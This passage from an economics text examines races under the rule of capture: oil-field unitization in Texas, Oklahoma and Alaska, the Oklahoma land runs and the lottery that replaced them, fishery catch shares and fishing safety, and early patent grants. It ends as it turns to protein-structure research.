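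Older federal fields are a better test of timing. Firms there could get the same exemption from the acreage limit, but they had drilled before they began to negotiate. Their talks were slow and often failed, just as in Texas and Oklahoma. Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, did not become a unit until 1939, 22 years after its discovery.

Another reason for the gap between Texas and Oklahoma, according to MacDonald, is that Texas needed fewer units. An operator that holds all the leases in a field doesn't need a unitization agreement. In random samples of about 300 fields from each state, 65 percent of the Texas fields had a single operator, compared with only 18 percent of the Oklahoma ones. But this explains little about the large fields, where most of the gains from unitization were. Only 8 percent of the large Texas fields had a single operator, and firms had unitized 46 percent of all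 the large Texas fields, compared with 91 percent of those in Oklahoma.

### Why the holdouts also blocked the laws

A law could compel holdouts to join a unit, but the holdouts could lobby against it. In Oklahoma, bills backed by large firms failed in 1941 and 1943. The legislature passed one in 1945, but it exempted old fields and required the consent of 85 percent. Opponents tried to repeal it in 1947. By 1951 the legislature was able to lower the threshold to 63 percent with little controversy.

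Libecap and Wiggins think Oklahoma succeeded partly because it had already limited how closely firms could drill and had made owners of small plots share wells. Small firms therefore had less to lose from joining a unit. In Texas, regulators gave small leases so many exemptions that one acre in Kilgore had 27 producing wells. By 1948 the state had about 3,400 small producers. Their trade association helped defeat even a voluntary unitization bill in 1947, and a weaker one passed in 1949 only after legislators added protections for firms that refused to sign. Repeated attempts to pass a compulsory law failed over the next 26 years.

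Libecap and Wiggins found no recorded opposition to unitization on federal land. Congress had first allowed units there in 1930, after competitive drilling at California's Kettleman Hills field began to reduce the government's royalties. Few small firms held federal leases, and the government, as landowner, stood to share in the gains from unitization. Oklahoma and Texas taxed oil production, but private landowners collected most of the royalties there.

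By 1985, according to Weaver (1986), Texas was the only oil and gas state without a statute requiring owners to cooperate, though firms there had formed many units. The Railroad Commission had encouraged this, sometimes through field orders that made refusing costly. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 177* (2017), a bill on unit operations in depleting fields, died in committee. Hargrove (2025), in *The Mineral Interest Pooling Act*, still describes Texas as a rule-of-capture state.

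In most states with a compulsory law, a majority has to approve a unit before the rest can be forced to join. In June 2000 the IOGCC listed thresholds ranging from 51 percent in Illinois to 80 percent in Colorado, Montana and Wyoming, while a few states, including Alaska, required no vote. Wyoming succeeded with unitization despite its high threshold, mainly because of federal policy and early agreement.

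### Matching costs with revenue

Firms that agree to form a unit can still write a bad contract if it doesn't match each firm's share of the costs to its share of the revenue. Suppose one firm gets 40 percent of the revenue but pays only 20 percent of the cost of new wells. A well that costs 100 and brings in 70 loses money for the unit, but this firm pays 20 and receives 28, so it wants the well. A firm that gets 20 percent of the revenue and pays 40 percent of the cost would oppose a well that costs 100 and brings in 150, because it would pay 40 and receive 30. When the shares match, a project that is profitable for the unit is profitable for every firm in it, so the firms can leave most decisions to the operator.

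In 47 of 60 agreements from the United States and Canada, each firm's share of costs matched its share of revenue. These included all 27 agreements that treated the field as a single whole. Another 19 set different shares for the early years, when oil flows under natural pressure, and the later years, when the operator has to inject water or gas. Nearly all of these 19 fixed a trigger for the switch in advance, such as a certain ratio of gas to oil, which left firms less room to fight over the timing. Matching shares was harder in fields where some firms held mostly oil and others mostly gas. Eleven agreements set separate shares for oil and gas, and only one of them matched each firm's overall share of costs to its share of revenue.

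Prudhoe Bay in Alaska was one of the other ten. Drillers found the field in 1968, with gas above the oil, and the companies negotiated from 1969 to 1977. There was no pipeline to take the gas to market, so they could not agree on what it was worth. They gave BP 51 percent of the oil area but only 14 percent of the gas area, while Exxon and ARCO each got 22 percent of the oil area and 42 percent of the gas area. The field also had two operators. MacDonald attributes this to prestige, since neither BP nor ARCO would let the other run North America's largest oil field.

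The companies then disagreed about how to use the gas. BP preferred to inject it to push out more oil, while ARCO and Exxon preferred to extract liquids from it and sell them through the oil pipeline. In February 1995 ARCO increased the liquids it sent down the pipeline from its side of the field, and BP cut its own by the same amount. ARCO increased its flow again, and BP offset that too. BP also asked a court for permission to build a pipeline inside the field just to keep its oil separate from ARCO's liquids. BP estimated that ARCO's plan would have reduced the field's output by 60 to 80 million barrels, though BP had an interest in a high figure.

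Firms usually settle such disputes in private mediation, so the lack of public disputes at other units is only weak evidence that matching shares prevented conflict.

### When a unit can do harm

Regulators could have forced the companies at Prudhoe Bay to accept a single set of shares, but this could have backfired. Smith and Libecap (2001) show in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that when a field holds both oil and gas, the firms may be able to improve on any unit plan with another arrangement that leaves none of them worse off and at least one better off. Compulsory unitization would then harm at least one firm, however well the regulator chose the formula.

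Compulsory unitization can also be unfair on an ordinary oil field. The majority may choose a formula that undervalues the minority's leases, and a few large firms can hold that majority because votes usually depend on acreage or cost share. The small firms in Texas were protecting a wasteful privilege, but they also had some reason to fear a bad formula.

Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, question the assumption that unitization is always better than competition. No unitization contract can cover everything that might happen on a field over several decades. The gaps can create an anticommons, in which several parties can each block the use of a resource and too little of it gets used. Mohan and Goorha suggest this may be why firms are often reluctant to join units voluntarily.

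An anticommons can also arise without a unit. Leonard and Parker (2017) compared drilling on more than 40,000 parcels on and around the Fort Berthold Indian Reservation, on the Bakken oil field, between 2005 and 2015. Government land policy had left the area with a mixture of private, tribal and fragmented ownership long before the boom. Where ownership was subdivided and fragmented, firms drilled later and were less likely to drill at all. Small plots had the opposite effect in East Texas, where each owner could drill alone, but a horizontal well in shale may have to pass under several properties, so one owner's refusal can hold up the rest.

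## The Oklahoma land openings

A race for land can be wasteful even though, unlike a race for oil, it does not damage the resource. Between 1889 and 1895 the U.S. government held five land races in what is now Oklahoma. The rules were so uniform that economists have used the races almost as an experiment.

Surveyors first divided the land into plots of 160 acres. President Benjamin Harrison set the first race for noon on April 22, 1889, and crowds gathered along the border. When soldiers gave the signal, people set off on horseback, in wagons and by train. They drove a stake into a plot they wanted, then went to a land office to register it. Klein's *Remembering the Oklahoma Land Rush* (2014) reports that up to a third went by train, though the rules barred trains from outrunning the horses. By nightfall settlers had claimed more than 11,000 farms.

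Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers who won a plot in the race got the title only after living on the land and improving it for five years. Single women, widows and immigrants could claim land, but most married women could not.

Congress declared that no one who went in before the land opened would "ever be permitted to enter any of said lands" or acquire any right to them. The Legal Genealogist's *When the Boomers met the Sooners* (2019) reprints the clause.

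The government later replaced the races with a lottery and then with sealed bids. The acreages below come mainly from the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

| Year | Earlier holders | Size | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Creek and Seminole | 1.9 million acres | Race |
| 1891 | Iowa, Sac and Fox, Potawatomi, Shawnee | Thousands of plots | Race |
| 1892 | Cheyenne and Arapaho | 4.3 million acres | Race |
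| 1893 | Cherokee | 6.3 million acres | Race |
| 1895 | Kickapoo | 183,000 acres | Race |
| 1901 | Kiowa, Comanche, Apache, Wichita, Caddo | 2.1 million acres | Lottery |
| 1906 | Kiowa, Comanche, Apache | 500,000 acres | Sealed bids |

### Whose land it was

This land counted as unowned only because the government had taken it from Native nations. In the 1830s the government forced the Cherokee, the Creek and others out of the Southeast and gave them land here in exchange. President Andrew Jackson had promised that they could keep it "as long as grass grows or water runs". After the Civil War the government made them give up part of it, largely to punish them for siding with the Confederacy.

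The government set aside about 2 million acres in the middle of present-day Oklahoma for other Native peoples it planned to move there (Maguire and Wiederholt, *1889 Oklahoma Land Run*, 2018). Settlers known as boomers campaigned to get this land for themselves, and the army repeatedly removed them. Congress gave way in March 1889, when it ratified an agreement in which the Creek ceded a large body of land (U.S. Supreme Court, *Smith v. Townsend*, 1893). The largest race, in 1893, was for land that had belonged to the Cherokee Nation since 1835 (Moser, *The Cost of Free Land*).

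The government's title to the 1901 land was especially doubtful. According to a history cited in *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024), when the Kiowa refused to deal with the commission sent to negotiate with them and their neighbours, the commissioners dictated an agreement themselves and later swapped it for an altered copy with counterfeit signatures. Even then, it was between 21 and 91 signatures short. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued to stop the process, but the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1903, two years after the lottery.

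This history also affects how economists should count the waste. The usual calculation compares what the land was worth to settlers with what they spent to get it, and ignores the loss to the earlier holders, who also valued the land. Some Native landholders had leased land to farmers and ranchers until the federal government declared many of the leases illegal, so federal policy was partly responsible if parts of the territory looked unused in 1889.

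### Measuring the race

In Barzel's model, claimants waste value by claiming a resource before the best date, which an observer can only estimate. In Oklahoma, the government set the opening date, and everyone who obeyed the rules started at the same moment and headed for plots of the same size. How soon after the opening someone claimed a plot therefore depended mostly on how hard people raced for it, and much less on when they thought the land would be ready to farm.

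*Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) uses the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims from the five races and the lottery. It finds that people raced faster when the land was better and when racing was cheaper.

The more surprising result is that cheaper racing does not reduce waste. Suppose a plot is worth $500 and hard riding becomes less expensive. A rider could keep the saving, but rivals can now afford to ride harder, so anyone who doesn't speed up is likely to lose the plot. Riders therefore spend the saving on more speed. Allen and Leonard conclude that racers dissipated potential rents in this way.

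Their results don't show how much of the land's value the racers used up by racing. People who arrive early for any reason can pick the best plots, which could also explain the effect of land quality. Lottery winners with early picks presumably chose the best plots too, without racing. The effect of racing costs is harder to explain that way.

In *The Costs of Free Land*, Bohanon and Coelho (1998) studied both the races and the lottery and concluded that competition used up some, if not all, of what participants gained from the free land. The share used up depends heavily on how many people took part.

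### How many people raced

Popular accounts describe 50,000 to 100,000 claimants competing for about 12,000 plots in 1889. The economists who studied racing speeds also compared such accounts with federal land-grant records and census data, and found that the accounts greatly overstate how many people raced for farmland. Reporters mostly described Guthrie, Oklahoma City and other town sites, where crowds were after town lots. In the 1892 opening, settlers left about four-fifths of the land unclaimed.

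A rough calculation supports them. The Census Bureau's figure of 50,000 for the 1889 race includes women and children, and only one person per household could claim a farm. In Payne County, part of which opened in that race, the 1890 census counted 6,872 people in 1,782 households, or 3.9 per household. At that rate, 50,000 people would make up about 13,000 households, for 12,000 plots. Some of those households wanted town lots, so there may have been enough farms for the rest. But some men probably raced alone and sent for their families later, which would mean more claimants.

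A smaller crowd wastes less money, because fewer people pay for the journey and go home with nothing. Suppose each claimant spends $60 to get there and an average plot is worth $500, so the 12,000 plots are worth $6 million in total. Then 50,000 claimants would spend $3 million, half the value of the land, while 13,000 would spend $780,000, or 13 percent.

But this covers only what people spent to take part. Even when there are enough plots for everyone, people may race hard for the good ones, as Allen and Leonard's results on speed suggest. So the waste was probably concentrated on the best land, while people who settled for poor plots had little reason to hurry. A smaller crowd also doesn't reduce the loss from farming land too early.

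Lew Carroll's diary, described in the Oklahoma Historical Society's *The Opening of Oklahoma*, shows that someone could fail to get land even with few competitors. He brought his family from Kansas in a wagon and searched for two days in April 1889, but they found nothing available that suited them and went home. In 1890 they moved to the Oklahoma border to wait for the next big opening, and they waited more than three years before he staked a claim to a free farm in 1893.

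### Sooners and lawsuits

People who sneaked in before the start became known as sooners. Troops patrolled the border but couldn't catch everyone, and sooners hid in brush and ravines until noon. Some legal entrants who reached a good plot found a sooner already on it. Others lost their plots to armed men who arrived after them.

According to Klein, about 5,000 claims were in dispute by 1892. That would be nearly half of the farms claimed on the first day if each dispute involved a different one, but some disputes may have been over town lots or the same plot.

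One of these disputes reached the Supreme Court. Alexander Smith, a railroad worker, had camped with his family on the railway's land inside the territory since January 1889. Soon after noon on opening day, he settled on a plot nearby. Eddie Townsend, who had waited at the border as the law required, challenged his claim. The local land officers sided with Smith, but their superiors in Washington overruled them, and the courts upheld Townsend's claim. Smith argued that the railway's land was not part of the land Congress had closed, but in April 1893, four years after the race, the Supreme Court held that Congress had meant "to put a wall around this entire Territory".

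The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule strictly. In *Payne v. Robertson* (1898), it also ruled against a deputy marshal who was inside the territory on official duty when the race began. In *Potter v. Hall* (1903), it was still considering whether someone could claim land if he had gone in earlier that spring but was waiting outside at noon.

These cases count against Epstein's claim that first possession is simple because it depends on a single fact. Officials had to find out who reached a plot first and where that person had been for the previous seven weeks, which was much harder to prove. This extra complexity was difficult to avoid, because without the ban on early entry the race would have started whenever the boldest people chose to go in.

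### From the race to the lottery

Before the 1893 race, the government made settlers register at booths near the border, so they competed for places in the queue. Dozens of people fainted in the heat. Some settlers sold their places, and others offered soldiers cash or liquor for better ones.

By 1901 officials wanted to end the races. HistoryNet quotes Ethan Allen Hitchcock, the secretary of the interior, on the "utter disregard of law and order" at earlier openings. John Lacey, a congressman from Iowa, said that five or six men often claimed the same plot and that Hitchcock "could not possibly do worse" than hold another race.

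About 165,000 people registered that July for the lottery of roughly 13,000 plots. Everyone who registered got a permit to inspect the land. Boys too young to take part drew the names from two large revolving boxes, one for each district. The winners then came to the land offices, 125 a day at each, and chose their plots in the order their names were drawn. A clerk marked each chosen plot with an X on a wall map, while people outside watched through opera glasses to see whether the plots they wanted were still free.

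The lottery was much more orderly, but it still caused some waste because people had to register in person. Poulos (2022), in *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship?*, reports Bohanon and Coelho's estimate that the uncultivated land was worth $3.10 an acre, or $496 a plot. With a 7.7 percent chance of winning, an entry was worth about $38, roughly four weeks' income at the time. Anyone who gave up more than that in fares, food and lost work could expect to lose money by entering. One elderly couple from Kansas lost their horses on the second day of the trip and walked for a month to register in time.

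Bohanon and Coelho found that the race and the lottery used up resources in different ways. The lottery gave people no reason to buy a faster horse or fight over a stake, but it drew far more entrants than any race, because slow people had the same chance as fast ones.

The government could have avoided much of the expense by accepting entries by post. Cheaper entry would have attracted more people, but if an entry had cost only a two-cent stamp, it would have taken more than 300 million entries, or about four for every person in the country, for the total postage to equal the value of the land.

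### Who gained

Newspapers valued the best plots next to the new town of Lawton at $20,000 to $40,000, when the average income in Oklahoma was about $500 a year. In a race, such a plot would have gone to the fastest rider or a well-hidden sooner, after many people had spent money trying to reach it. In the lottery, James Wood of Weatherford, Oklahoma, won first choice in the Lawton district. In an auction, most of such a plot's value would have gone to the seller.

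The government first used auctions in 1901, to sell town lots. According to a congressional report, the best lots in earlier openings had usually gone to whoever could arm himself as "a walking arsenal". In December 1906 the government sold the last large area of farmland by sealed bids. Winners paid what they had bid, so they gained only if the land was worth more to them than their bid. An auction favours people with money, but the government let winners pay in instalments if they lived on the land.

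The races also seem to have favoured people who could travel light. In Payne County in 1890, men on their own made up about 22 percent of households, compared with 2.5 percent in the rural Midwest, where most of the settlers came from. Women headed about 4 percent of Payne County households. They made up about 7 percent of those who registered for the lottery at El Reno, close to the share of rural Midwestern families headed by women. This comparison is only suggestive, since any new settlement might attract single men, and the lottery figure counts entrants rather than settlers.

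None of the methods helped the very poor much. Poulos cites estimates from the time that a settler needed $600 to $1,000 to start a farm, more than the average annual income. Nationwide, only about 64 percent of homestead claims between 1910 and 1919 led to a title.

### Was haste the point?

Douglas Allen has argued for decades that early settlement, which economists usually treat as the main drawback of homesteading, was its purpose. Allen and Leonard (2026) develop this argument in their book *Why the Rush?*. In their account, the government gave land to people on condition that they live on it because a settled population could hold disputed territory without an army. On this view, the settlers' losses were part of what it took to secure the West.

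This explanation fits the 1860s better than Oklahoma in 1889. By then the Confederacy was gone, and Native nations no longer posed a serious military threat. The government had also used the army to keep settlers out of the territory for ten years before the first race, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to fill it quickly. The Ronald Coase Institute's *Why the Rush?* (2024), a summary of a lecture on the book, lists Oklahoma as a special case.

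For the later period, Allen and Leonard argue that the threat came from the courts. The government had taken much of the remaining land in ways they might overturn. Once settlers had built farms and towns there, a tribe that won its case could expect to get money but not the land back. The 1901 opening fits this argument well. A year after the lottery, and before the Supreme Court ruled on Lone Wolf's case, the three new counties had more than 70,000 people.

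However, the government filled those counties by lottery. It could get land occupied quickly without a race, as long as the winners had to live there. Allen and Leonard's figures also show that 71,648 of Oklahoma's 85,361 completed homesteads began after 1895, when the races were over, though they exclude people who raced and later gave up or bought their land outright. So the government may have opened land before it was worth farming because it wanted rapid settlement, but that goal does not justify making people race for it.

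Early settlement strengthened the government's hold on the land by making it harder for Native nations to get it back. This benefited the United States at their expense, so anyone counting both sides' interests can't simply subtract that benefit from the waste caused by the race.

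## Fisheries: the race to fish and catch shares

A fishery with a cap on its total catch works much like the Oklahoma land rush, where the number of plots was fixed but people still spent money racing for them. Boats that fish without limit can ruin a stock, so regulators set how much the fleet may catch in a year and close the season once it has landed that much. This leaves enough fish to breed, but under the rule of capture the rest still belong to whoever catches them first.

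Suppose 100 identical boats each catch 1 ton a day, and the fleet's total catch is capped at 1,000 tons. The season lasts ten days and each boat gets 10 tons. If one owner buys an engine and gear that double his daily catch, he gets nearly 20 tons and everyone else gets slightly less. If all the owners do the same, each boat gets 10 tons again, the season lasts five days, and the owners have paid for 100 engines they didn't need. The per-well oil quotas in East Texas had the same effect.

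Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith write in *Slowing the race to fish* that an industry-wide cap on catches can make racing worse even though it leaves fish for the future. This is presumably because a crew that stays in port during a storm may find the season over by the time it can sail. Without a cap, the crew could still fish later, though perhaps for smaller catches.

Many regulators tried limiting the number of boats. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) describes how licensed owners responded by making their boats bigger and more powerful. Managers then restricted length, tonnage, horsepower, gear and crew size, and owners looked for other ways to outfish each other.

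A catch share removes this incentive. An owner with a right to 10 tons gets 10 tons with or without the new engine, so he buys it only if it makes those fish cheaper to catch or more valuable. Unlike unitization, catch shares leave each owner in charge of his own boat.

### Halibut off Alaska

Before 1995, Alaska's halibut fishery had a catch limit but no limit on the number of boats. The International Pacific Halibut Commission (1993) reported that the American fleet needed fewer and fewer days to take its limit as its boats became more numerous and efficient. When Canadian boats lost access to Alaskan waters around the end of the 1970s, more American boats took their place and the seasons did not get longer.

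By the early 1990s, some areas had only a few short fishing openings a year, known as derbies. Alaska's Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission notes that derbies held in bad weather could be dangerous for small boats. Crews also lost gear on the crowded grounds, and so much fish arrived at once that processors froze most of it (Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program*).

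The derbies even made the cap harder to enforce, because managers had so little time to react. From 1992 to 1994, boats landed an average of 48.2 million pounds a year against a limit of 47.1 million, according to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management Program* (2016). Landings stayed below the limit in every year from 1995 to 2015.

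Individual quotas began in 1995, and that year the season ran from March 15 to November 15. The council's review uses an index that compares the days on which boats fished with the longest possible season. This index averaged 0.01 in the three years before quotas and has ranged from 0.68 to 0.81 since.

The area off Washington, Oregon and California did not get the long season. The commission still planned one-day openings there in 1995, and it expected the main commercial fleet to exceed its share of the catch in the first ten hours (Federal Register, 1995).

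The slower fishery let processors sell more halibut fresh. The fresh share rose from 20 percent before quotas to an average of 48 percent over the next two decades. In 1997 boats landed about as much halibut as they had before quotas but earned $142 million, up from $87 million, in 2010 dollars. Quotas can't explain all of this increase, since revenue fell to $89 million the following year on a slightly larger catch.

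Ending the race did not guarantee plenty of fish either. Regulators cut the halibut catch limit from 59 million pounds in 2003 to 16 million in 2014. According to the council's review, biologists found no direct link between the quota program and the size of the stock.

### Thirty-nine fisheries

Halibut was an extreme case. Economists had long believed that catch shares end the race to fish, but had not tested the idea across many fisheries. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested it on 39 American fisheries in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*. They matched each one with a similar fishery that did not adopt catch shares at the same time, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair.

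They measured how compressed a season was by applying the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, to monthly landings. A fishery that lands the same amount every month scores 0, one that lands its whole catch in equal amounts over six months scores 0.5, and one that lands everything in a single month scores 0.92. If the score falls more in the catch-share fishery than in its match, the race has slowed.

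On average, catch shares slowed the race. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* estimates that fishers took about one month longer to land 80 percent of the catch. This is a small change compared with halibut, partly because some of the fisheries had never had one big derby. Earlier rules had already lengthened their seasons or split them into several small derbies.

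The average may also understate the effect of catch shares in the worst races. Monthly data can't show a season growing from two days to three weeks within the same month, and the study had no monthly data for Alaskan crab, which had some of the shortest seasons. On the other hand, boats leaving a catch-share fishery may have moved into the fishery used for comparison, which would have shortened its season and made catch shares look more effective than they were.

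In a handful of cases, the season became more compressed after catch shares were introduced. These were mostly cheaper species in fisheries where boats catch several kinds of fish. Birkenbach suggests that fishers caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave time for the more valuable ones, for which they also held quota. That isn't necessarily wasteful, since nobody else could take their share of either.

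A greater worry is that secure rights to one species may free up time to race for another that lacks them. Most boats in the West Coast groundfish fishery also fish for Dungeness crab, pink shrimp or salmon, which had no catch shares. Pfeiffer and colleagues think the boats may have shifted time toward those species after groundfish quotas began in 2011, because they could catch their groundfish quota later. They offer this as a possible explanation for other results and did not measure it directly. In Alaska, many of the boats that left the halibut and sablefish fisheries appear to have moved into other fisheries.

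### Going out in high winds

Commercial fishing in the United States kills workers at about 30 times the average rate for all occupations. Severe weather contributed to 80 percent of fatal accidents on West Coast fishing boats from 2000 to 2009. A crew can avoid much of this danger by waiting a day or two, but in a derby that may mean losing most of the year's catch.

West Coast boats that caught sablefish, a deep-water fish, with pots and long lines of hooks had a main season of only five to ten days in the late 1990s. Individual quotas began in 2001, and within a few years the season lasted seven months. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz, in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (2016), found that the rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016), the rate of safety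 incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent.

Pfeiffer later returned to sablefish with Petesch and Vasan in a study of eight fisheries. They counted a West Coast day as windy if the wind at the port of departure averaged more than 7.5 metres per second, about 17 miles an hour. Compared with boats that fished for sablefish under other rules, trips on windy days fell by about 40 percent. That is probably the safer figure, and it is still a large change.

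A 1996 congressional ban on new individual quota programs made another comparison possible. Sablefish managers could set a limit for each boat, but to comply with the ban they had to keep the main season too short for the fleet to catch all the fish it was allowed. Later in the year they divided what was left among the boats, with plenty of time to catch it. The same boats therefore raced in the main season but had no need to in the later one. The rate of trips in windy weather was about 70 percent lower in these later seasons. But each boat had only enough quota for one or two trips, so waiting for good weather was unusually easy.

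The table gives the results for all eight fisheries, with the two Gulf of Mexico ones combined.

| Fishery | Days open before quotas | Days open after | Change in rate of windy trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | 214 | −40% |
| Alaskan snow and tanner crab | 16 | 229 | −44% |
| Alaskan red king crab | 4.5 | 93 | No clear change |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | 99 for red snapper, 365 for grouper and tilefish | 365 | −35% |
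| Atlantic scallops (small-boat fleet) | 365 | 365 | −24% |
| Pacific whiting | 161 | 199 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish | 365 | 365 | More than +50% |

The crab results are less certain than the others because the researchers found no suitable fishery to compare them with. They also advise caution about the Gulf and groundfish results, because the comparison fleets may already have been on different trends.

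The exceptions make sense. King crab crews still hurried because they wanted to finish before starting on snow crab, and many whiting boats had to leave for Alaska's pollock season. Groundfish boats had never raced, because their old rules limited how much they could land every two months, which spread the fishing over the year. Under quotas they could catch their fish in fewer, more efficient trips, and they apparently cared less about the wind. But their total days at sea fell, so the number of windy days they spent at sea must have risen by less than the rate did, if it rose at all.

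The scallop fishery comes closest to a test of whether a cap alone intensifies the race to fish. Its small-boat fleet had only loose catch targets until 2008, then a firm quarterly cap without individual shares for two years, and then individual quotas. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated that a crew had to expect about $2,300 in revenue before it would set out on a windy day under the loose targets, $1,500 under the cap and $6,000 under quotas. The cap made crews somewhat more willing to go out in high winds, but the rate of windy trips did not rise. Regulators had excluded many boats when they introduced the cap, which may have eased the competition.

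The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on fishing in high winds. The federal institute for workplace safety reviewed Alaska's halibut and sablefish fleets and concluded that quotas had probably reduced the hazards but deaths had continued. The 87 percent fall in sablefish incidents comes from comparing a small fleet before and after quotas, so other safety measures may account for part of it.

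### Boats, crews and ports

Critics of catch shares say that they concentrate fishing rights among a few owners and hurt crews and small ports. Evidence from the Alaskan halibut program supports much of this. Szymkowiak and colleagues report that the number of halibut boats had fallen by 73 percent and quota holders by 44 percent by 2014. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports a smaller fall in boats, from 2,057 to 1,090 by 2010. The two counts probably start at different times, which would matter because many boats left as soon as the derbies ended.

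One aim was to reduce the number of boats, since the derby fleet was far larger than the catch required. The North Pacific council also tried to limit consolidation by capping how much quota one person could hold and how much one boat could land, and by restricting trading between size classes. Boats under 35 feet made up 38 percent of the halibut fleet before quotas and an average of 35 percent afterwards.

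No one seems close to controlling the market, either. Revenue was most concentrated among the sablefish boats that process their catch on board. By the measure used earlier for oil fields, their 2014 revenue was as concentrated as if about seven boats had shared it equally. That would not count as a concentrated market under American merger guidelines, and these boats also compete with many others.

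The program had more mixed effects on crews. It probably eliminated several thousand jobs, and the crew's percentage of each boat's revenue fell. Crew members who stayed reported higher and more predictable earnings over the season, more sleep and safer work. But this evidence comes from a discussion group of 18 people, some of them boat owners, because nobody had kept records of crew numbers or pay. Some of what economists count as waste in a derby is wages, so a more efficient fishery can leave many crew members worse off.

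Some of the gain now goes to people who don't fish. The council wanted quota holders to be on board, but it let most of those who had received the first shares hire skippers instead. Hired skippers landed 13 percent of the halibut in 1995 and 46 percent in 2010. The quota holder typically keeps 50 to 60 percent of the revenue, and the skipper pays the crew and the running costs out of the rest. Later buyers must be on board, but some reportedly ride along without working.

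The first holders got their quota free, while newcomers have to buy it. If the price reflects future profits, the seller collects most of the benefit of ending the race. Newcomers had bought more than half of the halibut quota by 2015, but prices had risen a lot and fewer people were entering the fishery.

Before quotas, Alaskan communities with neither a road connection nor commercial flights took in about 25 percent of the halibut and 45 percent of the sablefish, but by the late 2000s they took in almost none. Fresh halibut has to reach its buyers quickly, so the change that raised its price also favoured ports with an airport. In 2004 the council let small communities buy quota through non-profit organizations, but few could afford it.

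Szymkowiak and colleagues do not blame all of this on quotas, since catch limits and other fisheries changed over the same 20 years. Birkenbach argues that better design can solve many of these problems, and points to rules in the West Coast groundfish program that aim to prevent the consolidation seen in New England. Regulators are still assessing that program. Brannan, Errend and colleagues drafted the latest official review, *Review of the West Coast Groundfish Trawl Catch Share Program* (2025). In Alaska, the limits on trading kept small boats in the fleet but did not save the remote ports, and they made the fishery less efficient than it would have been with a freer market in quota.

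### Racing for a catch history

Once fishers expect quotas to be based on past catch, every fish they land brings in money now and may also earn them a larger share of future catches. This gives them a reason to fish harder than the price of fish alone would justify, and it gives people who would otherwise have stayed out a reason to start fishing.

In the small-boat scallop fishery, regulators began to develop a quota program in the early 2000s, and the fleet grew from 240 boats in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006 as owners tried to qualify. The regulators then used a cut-off date that excluded most of the boats that had entered from 2004 on, so many of those owners had spent money building a catch record that earned them no quota. A cut-off date prevents this waste only if fishers know about it early and believe regulators will keep to it.

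The North Pacific council was more careful with halibut. It chose individual quotas in December 1991 but gave shares only to people whose boats had landed fish between 1988 and 1990, so by then it was already too late to qualify by fishing more. The drawback was that the rule excluded people who started in 1991 but could give quota to people who had just quit.

The council also calculated each share from a person's best five years between 1984 and 1990. This spread the quota so widely that 92 percent of the first holders of halibut quota each got less than 0.25 percent of the quota in their area. In a survey soon afterwards, the most common complaint was that shares were too small to be worth fishing. In 1996 the council made it easier to combine small shares, and the proportion of holders selling quota rose sharply.

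## Patents and scientific priority

Any number of people can use the same discovery at once, so racing to make it can't deplete it the way racing depletes an oil field or a halibut fishery. The race can still be wasteful, because two rival laboratories may pay for the same experiments, and both may hurry and do the work badly.

Speed is also more valuable here than in the earlier cases. A two-day halibut season helped nobody, but a vaccine that arrives a year early can save many lives. So the benefits of some racing may outweigh the harm. The reward for being first also encourages people to publish what they find, which lets others build on it.

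An inventor who files first can get a patent, an exclusive right that normally lasts 20 years from the filing date. A scientist who publishes a finding first gets priority, the credit for it, which helps in winning grants, promotions and prizes. According to Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, people worry in both cases that those who rush to claim a result do less to refine it.

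### Granting patents early

In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977), the law professor Edmund Kitch argued for granting broad patents early, before anyone has turned the invention into a product. He compared these patents to mining claims in the American West, where a prospector who found ore could claim the ground around it and dig without worrying that someone else would start next door. An inventor with a broad early patent could take her time, share what she knew, and license other firms to work on different improvements instead of the same one. This resembles unitizing an oil field before anyone drills.

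Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith replied in 1980 that Kitch's proposal only moves the race to an earlier stage. If a broad patent is valuable, firms will compete to file for it first. Barzel's reasoning about land implies that identical rivals would file so early that they used up the whole gain.

John Duffy, another law professor, gave an answer to this in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* (2004). Unlike a claim to land, a patent has a fixed term, so a firm that files earlier also loses its patent earlier, and then everyone can use the invention for free. The race works like an auction in which firms bid by offering the public an earlier expiry date. The winner still gives up most of the gain, but much of it goes to the public.

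A fixed term can greatly change the outcome of a race. In the earlier example, identical rivals claimed a plot of land at year 0 instead of year 30.5, the best time. Suppose an invention has the same cost and the same growing income, but the winner keeps that income for only 20 years. The rivals then wait until year 37, when they first break even. The winner still gains nothing, but the income after the patent expires is worth 32.0 to the public in today's money, nearly all of the 32.6 that perfect timing would yield. A firm with no rivals would wait until year 67.5, when its 20 years would be more lucrative, and the total value would be only 22.5.

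The patent term has to be about right, though. With a 50-year patent, the same rivals would develop the invention in year 15, which is too early again. The example also leaves out the higher prices that patent holders charge, and it covers only bad timing. If ten firms each build a laboratory to pursue one patent, an earlier expiry date doesn't recover what the nine losers spent. Early filing can also leave too little of the patent term to earn back the cost of development, as when a drug company files before several years of clinical trials.

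### The race for protein structures

The waste from a race for discoveries is hard to measure because rivals rarely work on exactly the same thing, and losers often abandon the project and leave no record. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) avoided much of this problem in *Race to the Bottom* by studying structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

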